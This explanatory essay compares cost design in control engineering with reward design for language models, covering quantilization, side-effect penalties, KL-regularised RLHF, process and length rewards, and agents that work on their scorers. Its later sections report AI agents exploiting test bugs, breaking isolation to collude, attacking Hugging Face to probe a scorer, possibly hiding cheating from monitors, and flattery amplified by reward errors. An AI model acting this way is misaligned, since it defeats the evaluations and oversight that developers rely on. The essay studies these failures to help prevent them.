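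According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee holds only if the hidden part of the objective has an upper limit. The written score can therefore leave out harms of any size but only limited benefits. The web post *When to use quantilization* explains that, in this setting, quantilizing achieves the highest written score for a given cap on how much likelier any plan may become.

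The guarantee does not hold without an upper limit. Suppose half of people's plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, but the half with the higher written scores could be exactly the harmful plans. Carey proves that if hidden costs and benefits can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also ran three simulated tasks with flawed scores: a car that earned points for being far to the right instead of reaching the finish, a hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward, and a pinball game with a trick that the designer wanted to rule out. The optimisers exploited the flaw every time, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task with a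 theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee did not indicate where quantilizers would beat imitation. The quantilizers were trained networks that only approximated the ideal rule, which may explain some of these results.

The guarantee is harder to keep over long tasks. If a controller picks from the top half of actions at each of 20 steps, a whole sequence can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as before, even though no single step more than doubles in probability. To keep the guarantee, the controller has to rank complete plans, and it needs enough examples of them to identify the top 1 per cent. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

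### Charging for side effects

The designer can also add a term that penalises changes to the world in general, without listing what people care about. A strict form of this is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that a robot must keep omitted attributes at their starting levels.

In a version that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, the designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal, the robot estimates how well it could achieve it after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is a weight λ times the sum of the absolute differences between the two estimates. An action that breaks something usually makes some goals impossible, so it tends to have a high penalty even if no goal refers to the broken object.

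Suppose a cleaning robot can cross a room in 6 seconds by knocking over a vase, or in 10 seconds by going round it. One auxiliary goal is worth 1 and needs the vase intact, so losing it adds a penalty of λ. Knocking the vase over then costs 6 + λ and going round costs 10, so the robot goes round only if λ is above 4. If furniture blocks that route and the detour takes 30 seconds, λ has to be above 24. Like the delivery robot's penalty for entering the cycle lane, this one is a weighted term that other terms can outweigh. Raising λ far enough to protect the vase also discourages useful work, since cleaning a room changes what the robot can do next.

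The penalty's effect also depends on what the world is compared with. Victoria Krakovna and other researchers at DeepMind described two failures in 2018. In one, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the robot never acted, the intact vase counts as a side effect. After collecting the reward, the robot can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. In the other, the penalty compares the world with its starting state. A belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer who is about to eat it, and the robot can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away.

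## Do language-model agents show the same failures?

Laidlaw and colleagues penalised a policy for moving away from one that people already trusted, and developers of language models do something similar. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer. Further training adjusts the language model to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the original language model.

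### A score at the end and a charge for drift

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write this as a control problem. The state is the prompt x and the tokens written so far, and the control is the next token. For a response y of N tokens, the total reward is

R(x, y) − τ × [the sum, for t from 1 to N, of log(π(y_t)/π₀(y_t))],

where π(y_t) is the probability that the model now gives to token t, and π₀(y_t) is the probability that the original model gave it. The reward model scores only complete responses, so −R is a terminal cost. The other term is a running cost with weight τ. Its average over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

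The logarithms for the separate tokens add up to the logarithm for the whole response, so a developer can penalize drift at every token or once at the end. Brown and colleagues point out that the two methods are equivalent without discounting. They can still differ in how easily a model learns. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a score given only at the last token provides a weaker signal for earlier tokens as responses get longer.

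The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by e to the power R/τ, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores those responses 2 points higher than the rest. The best policy then flatters 45 per cent of the time at τ = 1, and 86 per cent at τ = 0.5.

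Rare errors are more sensitive to the weight τ. If one response in a million is nonsense that the reward model overrates by 10 points, the best policy produces nonsense 2 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and almost always at τ = 0.5.

The weight can be very small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, gives a weight of 0.001. The company also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps during its first model's 10,400-step training run. When the reference is updated like this, the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it ends up from the original.

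### Image generators

The control formulation also fits the training of image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, treat a change to those steps as the control u. If X(t) is the unfinished picture at time t, and time runs from 0 to 1, the cost is

J = the average of [∫ ½‖u‖² dt − r(X(1))],

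where r is the reward model's score for the finished picture. The running cost is squared control, and the terminal cost is minus the reward.

Here the square measures exactly what the developer wants to limit, whereas squared thrust was often only a convenient substitute for fuel. The average of this square over a run equals the KL divergence between the new process and the original one, provided both start from the same noise.

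The intended result is again the original probability of each picture multiplied by e to the power r. However, the controller can't choose the starting noise. Suppose two starting points are equally likely and no randomness is added afterwards, so one always leads to a picture scoring 0 and the other to a picture scoring 2. The second picture should appear 88 per cent of the time, but it still appears only 50 per cent, because the penalty for switching from one picture to the other is infinite.

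Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias by adding so much noise early in each training run that the finished picture no longer depends on the starting point. They prove that this noise schedule is necessary if the developer wants to be able to choose any noise level when generating pictures afterwards. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the training method to other noise schedules.

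Even a perfect solution inherits any error in the reward r. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that reward models are neural networks whose errors can be exploited, which can produce unwanted artefacts in the generated pictures. They add that most earlier methods for training diffusion models on a reward largely ignored the original model, and so left out the running cost that limits the effect of such errors.

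### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often check a model's final answer with a rule instead of a reward model. The resulting outcome reward is purely terminal and does not score the written reasoning. A sound proof and a guess with invented reasoning earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists memorised patterns and surface cues among the shortcuts that models can learn this way.

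The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning, usually with another trained model. This is a running reward, so it can have the same weakness as the points in the boat race. If each acceptable step earns 0.9, a ten-step solution earns 9, and adding twenty true but irrelevant remarks earns 18 more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models exploit process rewards by adding correct but irrelevant steps.

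In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a different loophole. They trained a step scorer on reasoning that people had marked, then used it to train three language models. When they added up the step rewards in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. In their example, the opening steps set out an approach and scored well, but the steps that carried it out contained errors and scored badly. The models learned to set out an approach and stop there.

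Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score of any step, which extra steps can never raise. Like the factory's peak demand, a minimum is not a sum of separate terms, so they reweighted the scores to put nearly all the weight on the worst step, which makes the ordinary sum almost equal to the minimum. With this change, training on step scores alone matched training on checked answers in 30 per cent as many training steps. The best model was trained on step scores combined with a small share of checked answers.

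A minimum has a loophole of its own, because one safe sentence can score as well as a complete solution. Cheng and colleagues also saw responses shrink to one step or none. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on competition mathematics with only step scores as its reward, using two published scorers:

- With one scorer, the reward was the score of the last step, and the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning.
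- With the other, the reward was the minimum over all steps, and the model wrote very little, which avoided errors by avoiding substance.

Rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 per cent, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of the gain in reward to style. Accuracy's failure to rise with the reward is more informative than its low level, because a model this small would probably solve few of these problems under any reward. Both scorers had also passed a simpler test, in which rewording a solution barely changed its score.

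Developers' own accounts mostly favour outcome rewards for reasoning. DeepSeek used rules to check answers and format. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or process, because it had seen reward hacking in large-scale training. With these rules, the first model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company abandoned process rewards because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, and because a model-based scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking". *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many process rewards were tried with three sizes of model and none was effective. Rewards that looked plausible for linear algebra differed greatly from those for logic.

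"Inevitably" is too strong given Cheng and colleagues' results, and outcome checks can fail too. In their experiments, the answer checker sometimes passed long, highly repetitive responses, and training then collapsed within five updates. DeepSeek still needed reward models for general requests, where no rule can check the answer. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. This is a practical way to stop before a proxy does harm, although DeepSeek based the limit on experience rather than a theorem.

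Some newer methods add a process reward only when the final answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and good reasoning adds at most 0.5, a wrong answer earns 0 however good its reasoning looks, so it can't outrank a correct one. A correct guess with persuasive but invented reasoning can still earn the full 1.5.

### Charging for length

Models trained to reason often write far more than a question needs, so developers add a penalty for length. This is a running cost in its simplest form, a fixed charge per token. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a standard version:

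reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of a set of hard problems in 2,000 tokens each, or 90 per cent in 8,000 tokens. With a length-penalty weight of γ = 0.00001, the long responses have the higher average reward, 0.83 against 0.69. At γ = 0.0001, the short ones do, 0.56 against 0.18. The rewards are equal at γ ≈ 0.000034. On easy problems that the model solves equally often either way, any positive γ favours the short responses, so the same weight can be right for easy problems and harmful for hard ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* names this mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one of two reasons why simple length penalties often lower accuracy.

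The formula also applies no length penalty to wrong answers, and a correct answer longer than 1/γ tokens scores below a wrong one. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) sets a similar ranking explicitly, with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. Suppose a model can give a wrong answer now or continue, with a probability p of finishing correctly and otherwise running over the limit. Continuing scores 2p − 1 on average, so the wrong answer scores better whenever p is below one half. The developer may accept this to save computing time, but a user with a hard problem might want the model to continue.

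*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once responses become shorter than the model needs. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) therefore applies a length penalty only when accuracy reaches a set threshold, and increases the penalty as accuracy improves. This puts correctness first, which no fixed weight can do for every problem.

Researchers disagree about why length penalties lower accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that a penalty on the whole response lowers accuracy because it cannot distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. Its method puts more of the penalty on steps that contribute little to the correct answer. It reports responses 64.3 per cent shorter on average, with accuracy 5.7 per cent higher than the original model's.

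*DLER* (2025), from Nvidia, attributes the lower accuracy to the optimisation instead. It keeps the crudest penalty, cutting responses off at a length limit, and improves the training procedure. It reports responses over 70 per cent shorter, with better accuracy than all the earlier methods it compared. The two papers started from different models and baselines, so their figures don't settle whether the penalty or the optimisation is at fault. *DLER* does show that lower accuracy under a length penalty doesn't prove the penalty is badly written.

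### Agents that work on the scorer

An agent, a language model that can run programs and use other tools, has more ways to affect its score than a model that only writes text. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the agent completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

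| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | over 270 | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and other evidence suggested to it that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The gap between the first and last rows shows how much the written score can exceed the intended one when nobody corrects for cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

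A developer might respond by penalising every detected case of cheating in training. The penalty would depend on detection, so a model could reduce it by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR found the open misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade monitoring.

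In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. METR cautions that there were so many records that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

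The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents involved impossible tasks. If a test gives credit only for success, an agent that reports that its task is impossible, as a solver would, scores no better than one that fails, while an agent that deceives the scorer may pass. Giving credit for correctly identifying impossible tasks would reduce the incentive to deceive, though designers would then have to check those reports too.

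### Where the analogy is weak

Model predictive control (MPC) minimises its written cost every time it plans, but a language model doesn't use its reward after training. Changing the reward therefore has no effect until the developer retrains the model.

Training uses the reward only to select the model, so the model may pursue something else in new conditions, as in goal misgeneralisation. Its behaviour also depends on the original model. Under the RLHF formula, if two responses have equal scores, the best policy produces them in the same proportions relative to each other as the original model did, so a bad habit can survive because the reward model never scored it lower than the alternatives.

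METR's findings show some of these differences. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, whereas equivalent ways of writing a controller's cost give the same best plan. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents expected the scorer to check that they had solved each task in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed with a simpler cheat.

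A control engineer could call this model error, because the agents misunderstood how the scorer worked. It is harder to explain in the same terms why some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to gather information for the group. An agent maximising only its own score would have had little reason to do this unless it expected something in return.

### One problem or two?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue for treating reward hacking as one problem across human feedback, feedback from other AI models and rule-based checks. In their view, the developer in each case reduces a complicated objective to a simple score, so very different behaviours receive the same score. Strong optimisation then finds the easiest ways to score well. This account also fits the heating controller that warmed its thermometer.

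For training, the mathematics supports comparing language-model agents with other controllers. Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards covers any policy, whether it comes from a planner or a neural network. Remedies such as limits on drift, early stopping and rewards that prioritise the outcome also apply to both.

One argument against this shared description is that it leaves out some of what matters most in a trained agent. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the concepts closely related to reward hacking, but a better reward may not fix it. They also cite evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can later deceive people in other settings. This does not happen in an ordinary controller. For example, a spacecraft that wastes fuel because its objective contains a squared-thrust term does not become more likely to misreport its position.

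It therefore makes sense to treat choosing a reward and choosing a cost as one problem, and what a model has learned as another that needs separate tests. It may be hard to tell which problem caused a given incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of agents' misbehaviour to check whether it can be traced to specific reinforcement learning. Without that information, a developer who corrects a faulty reward cannot be sure that the correction removes the cause.
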